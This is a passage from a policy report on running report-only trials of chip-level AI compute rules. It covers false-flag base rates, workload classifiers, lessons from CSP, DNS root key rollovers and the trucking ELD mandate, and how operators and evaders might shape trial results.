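If the evaluator misses some, the estimate is less precise. With six misses out of 60, the estimated miss rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could be from about 4 to 20 per cent.

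The authority has to vary the planted violations for the same reason it has to vary the operators. Suppose it writes ten forbidden programs and runs each 30 times. If ρ is 0.5 within each program, the 300 tests give only as much information as about 19 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 15 per cent instead of 1 per cent. It would be better to write more programs and run each one fewer times. A rule that forbids several things needs a separate set of tests for each, so five kinds of violation with 60 tests each would take 300 tests.

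The cost of staging a breach depends on the rule. To test a classifier that should detect training on chips reserved for inference (running finished models), an operator could train a small model for an hour on eight chips. At $2 per chip-hour, each test would cost $16, and 300 tests would cost $4,800. Actually breaching a limit of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million at the same price, if each H100 chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

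For compute limits, the authority could instead sign a test instruction that starts a job's count just 10^21 operations below the limit. At the same speed per chip, a job on 100 H100 chips would then cross the limit in about seven hours. This tests whether the chips detect and report the crossing, while the lower test limit described above tests whether they count operations correctly. For location rules, a landmark could delay its replies by 20 milliseconds to simulate the chip moving farther away. Moving a few chips would be a better test, because it would also show whether their registration and network details produced the right verdict.

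The analysts who read the log should not know which violations are planted, or they may look harder for them. Before the trial, the authority and the operator could seal a list of planted jobs and publish its hash, then open the list once the analysts have finished. The sealed list also protects the operator from being accused over a breach it agreed to run. Reports are more likely to go missing at weekends, after software updates and at small sites, so some planted jobs should cover those cases.

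Planted violations also help estimate how many real ones occurred. If the evaluator catches 90 per cent of the planted jobs and the authority confirms 18 real violations, the true number is probably about 20. This assumes that real violations are as easy to catch as planted ones, which may be false if an operator is trying to hide a job.

### Why most flags may be false

Suppose 10,000 jobs run during a trial and 20 of them break the rule. The evaluator catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the lawful jobs. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 violations and about 50 of the 9,980 lawful jobs. Only 18 of the 68 flags, or about one in four, are correct.

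These proportions come mostly from the base rate, the share of jobs that break the rule. Lawful jobs outnumber violations 499 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the violations do. For half the flags to be correct, the evaluator could wrongly flag no more than about 0.18 per cent of lawful jobs.

Measured error rates for workload classifiers are recent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Earlier classifiers had reached 95 per cent accuracy on cooperative cloud systems, but accuracy combines false positives with missed training. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published separate rates for their classifier, which uses power among other readings. It recognised 98.90 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work as training.

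In tests, 97.39 per cent of the classifier's flags were correct, but more than half of the test runs were training. Forbidden training should be rare on chips reserved for inference. The next table applies the error rates from those tests to the same 10,000 jobs.

| | Example above | Rahman and Tajdari's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 90% | 98.90% |
| Lawful jobs wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 3.06% |
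| Correct flags | 18 | 20 |
| False flags | 50 | 305 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 26% | 6% |

The classifier with the better detection rate produces a much worse list of suspects, because it wrongly flags six times as many lawful jobs.

The real figures could be better or worse than this. Rahman and Tajdari scored the classifier on 30-second windows, and a day-long job contains 2,880 of them. At a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, a lawful job would have about 88 wrongly flagged windows a day, so a rule that acted on any single window would block almost every job that long. A rule that required training to appear in most windows over several hours should make far fewer mistakes, unless the same feature of a job confuses the classifier every time. A report-only trial on long jobs would show how often that happens.

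Their data came from 1,404 runs that lasted less than three minutes on average, on machines with no more than eight chips. The non-training workloads came from fewer than 60 programs. When they left one ordinary workload out of the training data, accuracy on it averaged 97.6 per cent. Real fleets will contain many more unfamiliar programs, and the classifier may do worse on some of them.

The classifier estimates the probability that each window is training, and its users choose the cut-off probability at which it raises a flag. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false positives than a cloud company would. The authority can test several cut-offs on the same trial records, as long as the chips logged the probability and not just whether the classifier raised a flag. It needs both lawful jobs and planted violations to measure how many violations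 each cut-off catches and how many lawful jobs it wrongly flags.

Readings from outside the chip could provide a second check. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. From 930 recordings, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in the training data. All the recordings came from that one chip, and the models were fairly small, with 4 to 21 billion parameters. A second method helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Power use is one of the main signals in both methods, so both may misclassify the same lawful job.

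### What filled the logs of four websites

The CSP trials by Weissbacher and colleagues are the best available evidence on what a report-only log looks like in practice. The team collected more than 10 million reports from two personal pages, an institutional site and a popular analysis service. They turned each distinct cause of a report into a policy line that would permit it, then checked by hand whether the site really used the resource involved.

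| Site | Reports kept after cleaning | Distinct lines | Lines the site needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal page A | 1,100 | 14 | 3 |
| Personal page B | 21,800 | 221 | 14 |
| Institutional site | 48,000 | 226 | 38 |
| Analysis service | 7.1 million | 1,113 | 22 |

Only about 4 per cent of the reports from the analysis service were noise, meaning they came from something the site had not put on its pages, but these produced 1,091 of the 1,113 lines (98 per cent). Most of the noise seemed to come from visitors' browser extensions, such as ad blockers and price-comparison tools. Some came from internet providers that inserted their own images into pages.

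The noise was hard to filter out. Some extensions label their requests, but removing the labelled ones got rid of fewer than 5 per cent of the wrong lines. Counting reports did not separate the site's own scripts from the noise either. A price-comparison script that the site had never used appeared more than 22,000 times, while the site's own progress meter appeared 9,000 times. An attacker could also have sent forged reports to make a hostile script look popular.

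Running the trial longer made the noise worse. On personal page B, new legitimate resources stopped appearing after about two weeks, but new noise kept arriving at a steady rate. The 7.1 million reports from the analysis service came from only 14,400 internet addresses, so they were far from independent.

Operators' machines run monitoring tools, vendors' libraries and customers' programs that the operators did not write, and these could add noise to a log as browser extensions do. The share of noise on a chip fleet could be very different from 4 per cent. The more useful lesson is that the work needed to read a log depends on the number of distinct causes in it, not the number of records.

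Calzavara and colleagues used their own browser to avoid visitors' extensions, but their results still varied. Over 14 weeks of repeated visits, 682 violations disappeared, only 95 of them because the site had corrected its policy. The other 587, or 86 per cent, disappeared without any related change to the policy, probably because the page had loaded a different advertisement. Another 322 violations appeared on every visit.

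The 587 matter because a policy that blocks a site's advertisement for even one week has blocked something the site's owner wanted. A chip rule could likewise block a lawful job that runs only once, for three days. The authority should therefore investigate a false block even if it stops before anyone changes the rule.

### Sorting the records

Dropbox had to build a three-stage filter before its CSP reports were readable, according to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting*. A rule authority would need a similar process. The authority could start by grouping records that share the same clause, reason code and unusual input values, so that analysts review causes rather than individual records. For example, a hypothetical log of 24,060 location records might reduce to three groups.

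| Records | Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | One site and one landmark, with delays of 9 to 10 milliseconds | Wrong value in the latency table | Correct the value |
| 4,000 | Forty sites, all timeouts, starting on the same day | A software update slowed the evaluator | Repair the evaluator |
| 60 | One site, with delays of 90 milliseconds to every landmark | Someone may have moved the chips | Ask the operator, then inspect |

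When records are grouped by cause, the smallest group may contain the only real violation. Analysts would miss it if they started with the largest group and ran out of time, or if they discarded any group with fewer than 100 records.

Analysts next separate errors in the rule from real violations. If the rule would have blocked many unrelated operators at once, that usually suggests an error, because they are unlikely to all start violating it at the same time. A pattern at one operator is harder to judge. The analysts can compare it with the operator's earlier records, check whether other operators do similar work, and ask the operator for an explanation. They also need a written account of what the rule was meant to allow. Without one, they may argue about whether a block was false when they actually disagree about the rule's purpose.

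The authority then makes the narrowest change that removes the error. Raising every limit in the latency table would also clear the log, but it would make the rule useless. Something similar happened at dnb.no, a Norwegian financial site that Weissbacher and colleagues observed. The site collected CSP reports from June 2013 and began enforcing a policy in February 2014. By then the policy listed 74 permitted sources and allowed scripts written directly into the page, so it seemed to offer little more protection than no policy.

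After each change to the rule, the authority should test it on new jobs. Replaying the old log can confirm that the known errors are gone, but it can't show that the corrected rule works on other jobs, because those records prompted the correction. The count of clean jobs restarts from zero for the part of the rule that changed. The authority must also rerun the planted violations, because a looser rule may miss some that it used to catch.

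Repeating the trial also raises the risk of a misleading result. If a rule's false-block rate is exactly at the upper limit, each round has a 5 per cent chance of finding no false blocks by luck. An authority that ran up to three rounds, stopping at the first with no false blocks, would have a 14 per cent chance of being misled if its corrections had not lowered the rate. It can reduce this risk by setting the size of the final round in advance and using different operators for it.

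### When an operator cannot explain a flag

Some flags will stay in dispute because the operator would have to reveal a secret project to clear them. The authority then cannot tell whether the operator is protecting its methods or hiding a training run.

Two of Petrie and Aarne's design goals for flexHEG are relevant here: proving compliance should take little of a developer's time, and the hardware should be able to check a rule automatically without sharing details of the model with auditors. In a disputed case, the guarantee processor could run a slower, more thorough check inside the operator's building and release only a signed yes or no. For example, if the operator says a flagged job was inference, the check could confirm that the model's weights were the same at the end as at the beginning, without revealing the weights or what the model was doing.

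This works only if somebody has written the second check and both sides accept it. The weights test would also fail for a lawful job that makes small permitted changes to a model. For other cases, the two sides could agree on an independent expert who examines the program on site and reports only a verdict. They would need to choose the expert before the trial, because once there is a dispute, each side will distrust anyone the other proposes.

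The authority should put unresolved cases in their own category. Counting them as violations would penalize honest operators for keeping secrets, while counting them as false blocks would give dishonest operators a reason to claim secrecy and might lead the authority to loosen the rule to accommodate them. Suppose the analysts confirm 18 of the 68 flags in the earlier example as violations and 30 as false, and cannot settle the other 20. The false-alarm rate is then between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent, and the number of violations caught is between 18 and 38. Publishing both ranges would show operators and approvers how much of the result depends on jobs that nobody outside the company has seen.

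## What a report-only trial cannot show

Even if operators explained every flag, a report-only log would not show what happens when a chip stops a job, because no chip in the trial does so. Once a rule binds, flagged jobs fail, other software tries to restart them, and the operator's staff look for help.

### The enforcement action never runs

In report-only mode, a chip never runs its enforcement code, so even a year-long trial might not reveal a bug in that code. For example, the chip might pause a job without saving its progress, or stay locked after receiving a corrected ruleset. An untried off switch caused Cloudflare's second outage of 2025 in a similar way.

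The rule authority can look for such bugs by triggering the action on purpose. It could sign a ruleset that forbids everything, enforce it on a test cluster and run a job there. Engineers would check that the chips stopped, that the job's progress survived, that the error message showed the right reason, and that the chips started again after a correction. The ruleset should work only on the test chips it lists and expire within a day, because an attacker who could install it elsewhere could shut down a data centre.

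A drill needs enough chips to reveal rare faults. Suppose one chip in 100 never recovers from a lock. A drill on 64 chips would miss this fault 53 per cent of the time (0.99^64), and one on 300 chips would miss it 5 per cent of the time. If the authority later locked 20,000 chips by mistake, about 200 of them would need repair.

Test clusters have no customers and no training runs that have been going for a month, so the authority also needs a few operators who agree to a real stoppage. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 2,000 chips for an hour costs $4,000, which the authority could pay. The operator could agree to a drill in a given month without knowing the date. The drill would also measure how long the authority takes to answer a call for help at night.

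### The job carries on after the first violation

Suppose a candidate rule would block a job that prepares training data. In report-only mode, the job finishes, 40 other jobs use its output, and each of them breaks the rule too, so the log records violations in 41 jobs. Under enforcement, the chips would have stopped the first job, and the other 40 might never have started. Marking the first violation in each job, as suggested earlier for long training runs, doesn't help because the violations are in different jobs.

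Web browsers produce the same kind of excess. If a report-only policy forbids a script, the browser still runs it, then reports any forbidden images or scripts that the script requests. If the browser enforced the policy, it would block the first script, so those requests would never happen.

The log also leaves out events that a block would have caused. If a wrong entry in the latency table made a location rule block jobs at one data centre, the operator's scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips) might send them to a backup site whose entry might also be wrong. No job moves during the trial, so nobody discovers the second error until the first has already stopped work.

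Analysts can treat the first would-block record in a chain of jobs as a measurement and everything after it as an estimate. To improve the estimate, an operator could feed the records into a simulation of its scheduler in which each block takes effect. The simulation would show where the scheduler sends the jobs next, but not how the operator's staff would change their plans. The authority could then run the rule at those sites before enforcing it.

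### When the two modes check different things

Some systems apply different checks in report-only and enforcing modes. Browsers, for example, ignore `sandbox` in a report-only security policy. The built-in Kubernetes security rules for pods, the small groups of programs that it runs together, also differ by mode. Engineers usually submit a template from which Kubernetes creates the pods. The warning and audit modes check both templates and pods, but the enforcing mode checks only pods.

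An engineer who submits a forbidden template in warning mode sees the problem immediately. If the administrator then replaces warnings with enforcement, Kubernetes accepts the same template without a warning but rejects its pods. The engineer sees that the submission succeeded but the program isn't running. Administrators can avoid this confusion by leaving warnings on after enforcement begins.

The number of log entries can also differ between report-only mode and enforcement. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, has a permissive mode that logs forbidden actions but allows them. It stores each permission in a cache, and while the permission remains there, the program can repeat the action without producing another entry. In enforcing mode, SELinux refuses the action each time and can log every attempt. The permissive-mode log might therefore contain only one entry for a program that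 breaks a rule a thousand times an hour.

In the chip design described earlier, the report-only evaluator works on a copy of the data, so a trial would not show how much waiting for checks would slow a job. Under some binding rules, the data would have to wait for the evaluator's decision. If a training step takes two seconds and each step waits 50 milliseconds for a check, the job runs about 2.5 per cent slower. On 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, that costs $5,000 an hour.

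Recording how long each verdict takes would give a rough idea of the delay. A better test would add a third mode for a few hours, in which the data waits for the verdict and then passes regardless. Engineers could also run the same lawful and forbidden programs in report-only and enforcing modes on a test cluster, and investigate every difference between the logs.

### From one chip to a whole job

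The chips in a large training job exchange results every few seconds, so one stopped chip usually halts the whole job. Slowing a chip may be little better than stopping it. If every chip must finish a step before any can start the next, one chip running at a tenth of its normal speed slows the whole job to about a tenth of its normal speed.

If a rule has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly blocking each chip in a month, and these faults are independent, a job on *n* chips has a (1 − 0.00001)^*n* chance of getting through the month without a wrongful block. Operators limit the damage by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the job's state from which it can restart. If a job saves a checkpoint every hour and takes half an hour to restart, each interruption wastes an average of one hour on every chip, with half an hour of work lost and half an hour spent waiting.

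| Chips in the job | Chance of an interruption in a month | Average interruptions a month | Average chip-hours lost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 | 100,000 |

The average loss grows with the square of the job's size, because a job with ten times as many chips stops ten times as often and idles ten times as many chips each time. At $2 per chip-hour, the average loss is $20 a month for the smallest job in the table and $200,000 for the largest.

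A month-long trial on 100,000 chips would record one false block on average, with a 37 per cent chance of recording none. An analyst might dismiss one record from one chip, but under enforcement that block could have stopped a job running on all 100,000. The authority should therefore use the job size in each record to count the chips that would have stopped, as well as those that failed the check.

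Assuming that chips are blocked independently gives close to the highest possible chance of an interruption. If the rule always blocked either all of a job's chips or none of them, that chance would be 1 in 100,000 for a job of any size. Hardware failures also cause many more interruptions than this rule would. The helper processors on the Delta supercomputer failed about once per chip every 340 days, nearly 9,000 times as often as the false blocks in the example. Even if newer hardware were 100 times as reliable, it would fail almost 90 times as often as these false blocks occur.

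Operators of large jobs can therefore tolerate an occasional random block. A block that recurs after every restart is much more serious, because the job will never finish. This may happen if the evaluator misreads something about the job itself and stops it at the same step each time. In report-only mode, the same job runs past that step and leaves one record. To tell a recurring block from a random one, an operator could restart the job on a test cluster with the rule enforced, using a checkpoint from before the flagged step. This is practical only if the job, or a smaller version of it, fits on the cluster.

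Restarts can also spread a fault to other chips. If 20,000 chips check their location once an hour, the landmark answers about six requests a second. If the rule blocks them all and each tries again every ten seconds, that rises to 2,000. An overloaded landmark answers late, which makes a chip seem farther away under a timing rule. Chips that were passing the check may then fail it and send still more requests. A trial with hourly checks would not produce that load, so engineers should test each landmark with artificial traffic. They could also make blocked chips wait longer after each failed attempt.

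### Google's outage of 14 December 2020

Holding back enforcement can hide a fault until enforcement begins. Google's login system failed in December 2020 because of an error that had been in place since October but had no visible effect until enforcement began.

The User ID Service failed. It holds a unique identifier for each account and handles login credentials, according to IT World Canada. Google's software automatically adjusts each service's quota of computing resources to match its use. In October, engineers registered the User ID Service with a new quota system but left parts of the old one in place. Those parts reported the service's usage as zero.

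A grace period delayed enforcement until 14 December, when the resource-management software cut the quota of a service that it had wrongly recorded as idle. The account database no longer had the resources to save updates, so its data went out of date. According to SecurityWeek, the service rejects requests as a security measure when it detects outdated data. People therefore could not get into their accounts.

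Users could not get into Gmail, YouTube or Google's cloud services. IT World Canada reports that the outage lasted 47 minutes, while SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) puts it at more than an hour. Google had safety checks to prevent unintended quota changes, but they did not cover a single service reporting zero load. Google said the problem "was immediately clear as the new quotas took effect", which was about two months after the change that caused it.

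A grace period delays an action, but people may still not know what the action will be. If the quota software had published the cut it was due to make, an engineer might have noticed that one of Google's most important services was about to lose its resources. Report-only mode can give this warning if it calculates the full consequences of a verdict and someone reads the result.

A similar fault could affect chips during a change of operating licence. Suppose chips have to move to a new licence format, and the old licences remain valid until 31 March. A bug prevents some chips from reading the new format, but they keep working on their old licences. If the daily heartbeat contains only "licence valid", every message will look normal until all the chips with the bug stop working on 1 April.

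The authority could find the bug earlier by having each chip report whether it would still run without its old licence. It could also end the grace period on different dates for different sites, starting with small ones. Values that make no sense, such as zero operations from a chip that has been busy all day, should count as errors and prompt an investigation before any enforcement date.

### Counting the wrong thing before a root key change

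An accurate log can still lead to a poor forecast if it counts the wrong thing. Engineers faced this problem in 2017 when they prepared to replace a cryptographic key used across the internet.

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. A user's device sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds the answer and often belongs to the user's internet provider. Many resolvers also check digital signatures on the answers. The signatures form a chain that begins with a single root key, and each of these resolvers keeps a copy of the key's public half. If the root key changes and a resolver doesn't have the new one, its checks fail and its users can't look up names.

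ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the DNS, planned to change the key for the first time on 11 October 2017. It published the new key that July but kept signing with the old one. Resolvers that update themselves accept a new key after seeing it for 30 days. Some also had a new feature for reporting which keys they trusted to the root servers. This worked much like a report-only trial, because resolvers could report that they lacked the new key while still working normally.

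By September, two of the root servers were receiving reports from about 1,300 addresses a day. After the 30 days, about 8 per cent of those addresses still lacked the new key, and the figure was not falling. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) identifies this as the main reason ICANN postponed the change. Planners had expected that, in the worst case, up to 13 per cent of internet users would be unable to look up names.

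The share of reporting addresses that listed only the old key then rose to 42 per cent in early 2018 (about 509,000 of 1.2 million). Most of those addresses had sent a single report. Müller and colleagues examined the other requests that such addresses had sent to one root server. Many were for the domains of one VPN provider, a company that routes customers' internet traffic through its own servers. The provider's Android app contained a small resolver that had only the old key. A phone with this app could count as much in the data as a resolver that served a whole internet provider. After the company updated its software, the share fell back to about 8 per cent.

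Noise also came from resolvers that reported keys nobody had ever used for the root, and from addresses that reported the new key on one occasion and only the old key on another. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) suggests that the inconsistent reports could happen when several resolvers share an address.

APNIC's *The uncertainty of measuring the DNS* (2018) argues that the important questions were how many users the change would affect and how easily they could recover. APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, looked for resolvers separately, using test requests in online advertisements. That method and the key reports each found about 700,000 resolver addresses, but only 33,000 appeared in both sets. The number of affected resolvers can also be a poor guide to the number of affected users. Before the change, measurements suggested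 that larger DNS messages might cause trouble for up to 6 per cent of resolvers, but those resolvers served less than 1 per cent of users.

ICANN changed the key on 11 October 2018, although that summer the share of resolver addresses reporting only the old key had been about the same as when it postponed the change. By October, it had evidence that few users depended on those resolvers.

Müller and colleagues followed 35,719 resolver addresses through a network of small measuring devices. In the 56 hours after the change, 2.7 per cent of the resolvers began to fail their checks and 2.1 per cent stopped checking signatures. Only 175 devices, about 1 per cent of the measuring points, relied entirely on failing resolvers, and the trouble lasted an hour or less for more than 70 per cent of them. Another 166 devices used a failing resolver but had at least one that worked. The earlier reports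 could not have shown these backups because each report described only one resolver's keys.

Some serious failures still occurred. The Irish internet provider EIR had a widely reported outage, and Müller and colleagues found strong signs that the key change had caused it. Months later, when ICANN revoked the old key in January 2019, the root servers received many more requests. Reports about which keys resolvers held did not predict how the resolvers would behave after the old key was revoked.

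The change also took effect gradually, because resolvers can keep their copy of the signed key list for up to 48 hours. About 7 per cent had the new version within an hour, and more than half had it after 16 hours. Engineers could therefore see the first failures while many resolvers still had the old version. If a chip rule took effect everywhere at once, engineers would not get this early warning.

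Before ICANN changed the key again on 11 October 2026, two measures of readiness gave opposite forecasts. Wessels and Arends counted resolvers and found that more than 95 per cent of those sending reports had the new key. In *Rolling the Root Key*, Huston (2026) used APNIC's advertisements to count users. In April, fewer than 20 per cent of users whose resolvers checked signatures appeared to have a resolver with the new key.

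Huston called this result improbable and suspected that the test was at fault. A resolver that lacked the key was supposed to return an error, but a device that receives an error often asks a different resolver, which may give a different answer. Adding one more link to the test also lowered the share of users who appeared to have the new key from 17 to 12 per cent, although their resolvers had probably not changed.

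The resolver count proved the better forecast. ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no publicly known major disruption in the first days, but it did find isolated complaints, including one about mail servers with older versions of Ubuntu Linux and one about a home router that had only the old key.

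Counting users was the right aim in both years, but the only method available in 2026 was unreliable. A rule authority could face the same choice between counting chips, which is easy, and counting the work that depends on them, which is harder. Suppose a trial flags 20 of 200,000 chips, or 0.01 per cent. If the flagged chips are spares on a test bench, enforcement would disrupt almost nothing. But if each is part of a different job running on 5,000 chips, enforcement could stop work on half the fleet.

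The authority could compare its count of the chips the rule would stop with operators' accounts of which customers or projects depend on the flagged jobs. If the two disagree, it should examine individual cases before deciding which to trust, as Müller and colleagues did when they traced the VPN app.

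## How chip operators and evaders behave before a rule binds

Chip operators would have a strong reason to influence the records from a trial, because those records help determine which rule they must later obey. The owners of the DNS resolvers that reported their keys before the root key change had little reason to influence the count. If chip operators change what they run during the trial, its records will be a poor guide to what the rule would block once it binds.

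The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic statement of this problem in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Economists were forecasting the effects of new policies from statistical patterns in past data. Lucas objected that those data reflected decisions people had made under the old policy, and that people would decide differently under a new one. For example, past data suggested that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, but once people expect inflation, they change their behaviour and the pattern breaks down. Estrella and Fuhrer, two Federal Reserve economists, explain that forward-looking people act partly on their forecasts of future policy.

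Operators' behavior can bias the log of a report-only trial in either direction. Some may not bother to comply because they see no penalty, so the log contains more violations than enforcement would produce. Others may hide their doubtful jobs because they expect a penalty later, which lowers the count. The total number of logged violations does not show which effect is larger.

### What operators and evaders could gain

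An operator who expects regulators to use the log against it has reason to postpone jobs that might be flagged or move them to chips outside the trial. Suppose the evaluator would flag ten of its jobs in a month, and the operator moves eight of them elsewhere. The log then contains two flags instead of ten. Some of the missing jobs may be lawful work that merely looks suspicious, and those are the most important cases for the trial to record. If the rule later covers every chip, the operator won't be able to move those jobs, and the rule will block all ten.

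An operator that wants the authority to drop the rule benefits from false blocks. If it notices a wrong entry in the latency table, it could report the error immediately, or say nothing and later cite thousands of records as proof that the rule doesn't work. The authority can remove most of this benefit by counting the causes of false blocks instead of the records. It could also give operators a deadline, such as 14 days, to dispute a record.

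An evader, someone who means to break the rule without getting caught, can use the trial to learn what the evaluator flags. Under enforcement, an evader who guesses wrong has the job stopped. In report-only mode the job still finishes, and anyone who can read the records learns which work the evaluator flags. The evaluator may therefore catch fewer violations after the trial than during it. The authority should plant a new set of test violations shortly before enforcement begins, because a miss rate measured in the first month may be out of date by then.

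Announcing a trial also warns companies that a rule is coming. When the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted advanced chip exports in 2022 and 2023, it made the rules enforceable before the public had finished commenting, partly to prevent stockpiling, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. A public trial would give companies time to stockpile chips that have no guarantee processor.

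### Electronic logging devices in American trucks

The federal limit on American truck drivers' working hours is the closest real example of a rule that regulators enforced lightly and then strictly. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logs that were easy to falsify. From 18 December 2017, nearly all of them had to use an electronic logging device (ELD), which is harder to manipulate.

Enforcement was light until the end of March 2018. Inspectors who found a truck without a device recorded the violation in a temporary category that did not affect the company's safety score, according to CCJ's *All carriers and fleets need to prepare for ELD violations*. They also let the truck stay on the road. From 1 April, the violation counted towards the score and inspectors could order the truck to stop.

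*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small trucking companies, before and after the mandate, with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier. The study used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to Walton College's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. If violations had fallen equally in both groups, the cause would probably have been something other than the mandate, such as the weather.

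The table gives the share of inspections that found a violation of the working-hours rules. The figures for owner-operators (drivers who run their own trucks) cover only intentional violations. They come from the researchers' own account in Material Handling & Logistics, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* The figures for all companies are from Supply Chain Dive.

| | Before the mandate | Light enforcement | Strict enforcement |
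|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent owner-operators** | 10.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| **All companies** | 6% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

More than half of the improvement among owner-operators came during light enforcement. But a regulator who used that period to predict violation rates under strict enforcement would have overestimated the rate for owner-operators by a third and the rate for all companies by about half.

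Drivers also changed behaviour that the devices did not record. Companies with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer working-hours violations after the mandate but 26 per cent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding. Most of these drivers earn more when they deliver more, so they may have driven faster to make up for lost hours. Scott and colleagues call this shift offence displacement. Crashes among small companies did not fall relative to large ones and may have risen. A chip rule could likewise reduce logged violations while operators did more of some other risky work, so the authority needs to track the harm the rule is meant to prevent as well as violations.

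The light period was not a true report-only trial. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the mandate left the limits on working hours unchanged, so a driver who worked too long was still breaking a binding rule. Police could also fine drivers who had no device. Some owner-operators may have waited until April to start using one, according to Overdrive's *Some pain amidst the gains*. If so, part of the second fall came from new devices rather than tougher penalties.

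A data analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* questioned some of the results, finding that speeding violations had fallen, possibly because many companies installed speed-tracking systems with their logging devices. The analyst did not dispute the crash findings. The regulator's own figures also show working-hours violations falling, but its chief enforcement officer said that violations for false logs had not fallen to match.

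### Why a few large chip operators may behave differently

The mandate covered millions of drivers, so no driver could expect to change the national figures, and inspectors rarely checked any one of them. In a trial with 50 chip operators, each would supply a noticeable share of the records, and the chips might check compliance every hour. A large operator would therefore have more to gain from shaping the results than any driver did, but would also be more likely to get caught.

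Overdrive's *Stoking the log fires* reports that most small trucking fleets put off buying the devices before the mandate took effect, hoping that a drivers' association would overturn it in court. A large chip company could do more to defeat a rule by paying for the lawsuit itself and using false blocks from the report-only trial as evidence.

The large trucking companies look more like chip operators, but they hardly changed their behaviour because they already had the devices. The study therefore provides little evidence of how a big company responds when a rule is new to it.

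### Keeping a rule in report-only mode permanently

The trucking figures also support the more hopeful view that reporting itself can deter violations. Working-hours violations among owner-operators fell by a quarter during light enforcement. If reporting deters enough people, the chips may never need to block anything.

Aarne and Petrie describe international agreements in which chips would only report, and states would respond to violations by imposing sanctions, halting chip sales or leaving the agreement. If states investigated before acting, a wrong entry in a latency table would lead to an inquiry instead of idling 20,000 chips. Petrie and colleagues add that chips without enforcement would give governments no new coercive power.

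Aarne and Petrie also argue that such an agreement may be more stable than one the chips enforce. Their model has two rival states, and keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one state breaks it, both race to develop AI. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*, which is worth 0 to both. Otherwise the winner gets *W* and the loser gets 0. If the state that breaks the agreement has a probability *p* of winning when there is no catastrophe, it can expect to gain

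*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p*

and it should keep the agreement if this is less than 1. In their main example, *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 0.1, so breaking the agreement pays only if *p* is above about 0.74.

The type of agreement affects *p*. When chips only report, the other state can respond as soon as it detects the violation, because its own chips are unrestricted. That keeps *p* near 0.5, and breaking the agreement is worth about 0.68. When chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly evades them can race ahead while its rival's chips still obey. If this raised *p* to 0.8, for example, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.08, and the state would be better off doing so.

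The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If *W* is 2, a state does better by breaking the agreement once *p* exceeds 0.56. In the model, losing to a rival is no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie consider unrealistic. The unrestricted chips that allow a quick response would also let both states start racing immediately, so the agreement could collapse suddenly.

Relying on reports is weakest against actors who do not fear punishment. Petrie and colleagues cite terrorist organisations, which may be indifferent to punishment, and powerful states, which can resist it. Aarne and Petrie concede that the actors most likely to misuse chips are the least likely to respond to sanctions and could smuggle chips out of the authorities' reach. A stolen chip in report-only mode keeps working for the thief, whereas one that needs an operating licence stops when the licence expires.

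Permanent reporting could therefore work for a compute limit on well-known companies, which have business to lose and sites that inspectors can visit. It is a poor substitute for enforcement when the rule is meant to make stolen chips useless.

### Amnesty for recorded violations

Recording violations deters people only if the records can lead to penalties. But a trial meant to find mistakes in a rule needs operators to run their usual jobs without fear of being penalised. The authority could offer an amnesty for violations recorded during the trial, though other parts of government might not honour it.

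In 2003, American baseball players took drug tests meant to show how common steroid use was, according to Baseball Prospectus. Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Ninth Circuit Relaxes Electronic Search Procedures* (2010) explains that the players' agreement with the league made the tests anonymous and confidential. Federal investigators were already looking into a suspected steroid supplier. In 2004, they obtained warrants for the results of fewer than a dozen players but seized about 100 positive results.

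An appeals court called the seizure "an obvious case of deliberate overreaching", according to ABA Journal's *Feds Intentionally Overreached Seizing 100 MLB Steroids Tests, 9th Cir. Rules*. The players' lawyer also considered the court's revised 2010 ruling a victory. But some of the names had already leaked to the public, as Ifrah Law notes, so the ruling could not keep them secret.

Chip operators have similar reasons to worry. American authorities were hiding trackers in AI server shipments to help build legal cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). In the original Chip Security Act, exporters' duty to report evidence also covered "unauthorized use", according to CSIS. A would-block record might count as such evidence, whatever the rule authority had promised. An amnesty would therefore need a law that binds prosecutors and other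 regulators, and an international trial would need such a law in each country. Keeping identifying details out of the records would give investigators less to seize.

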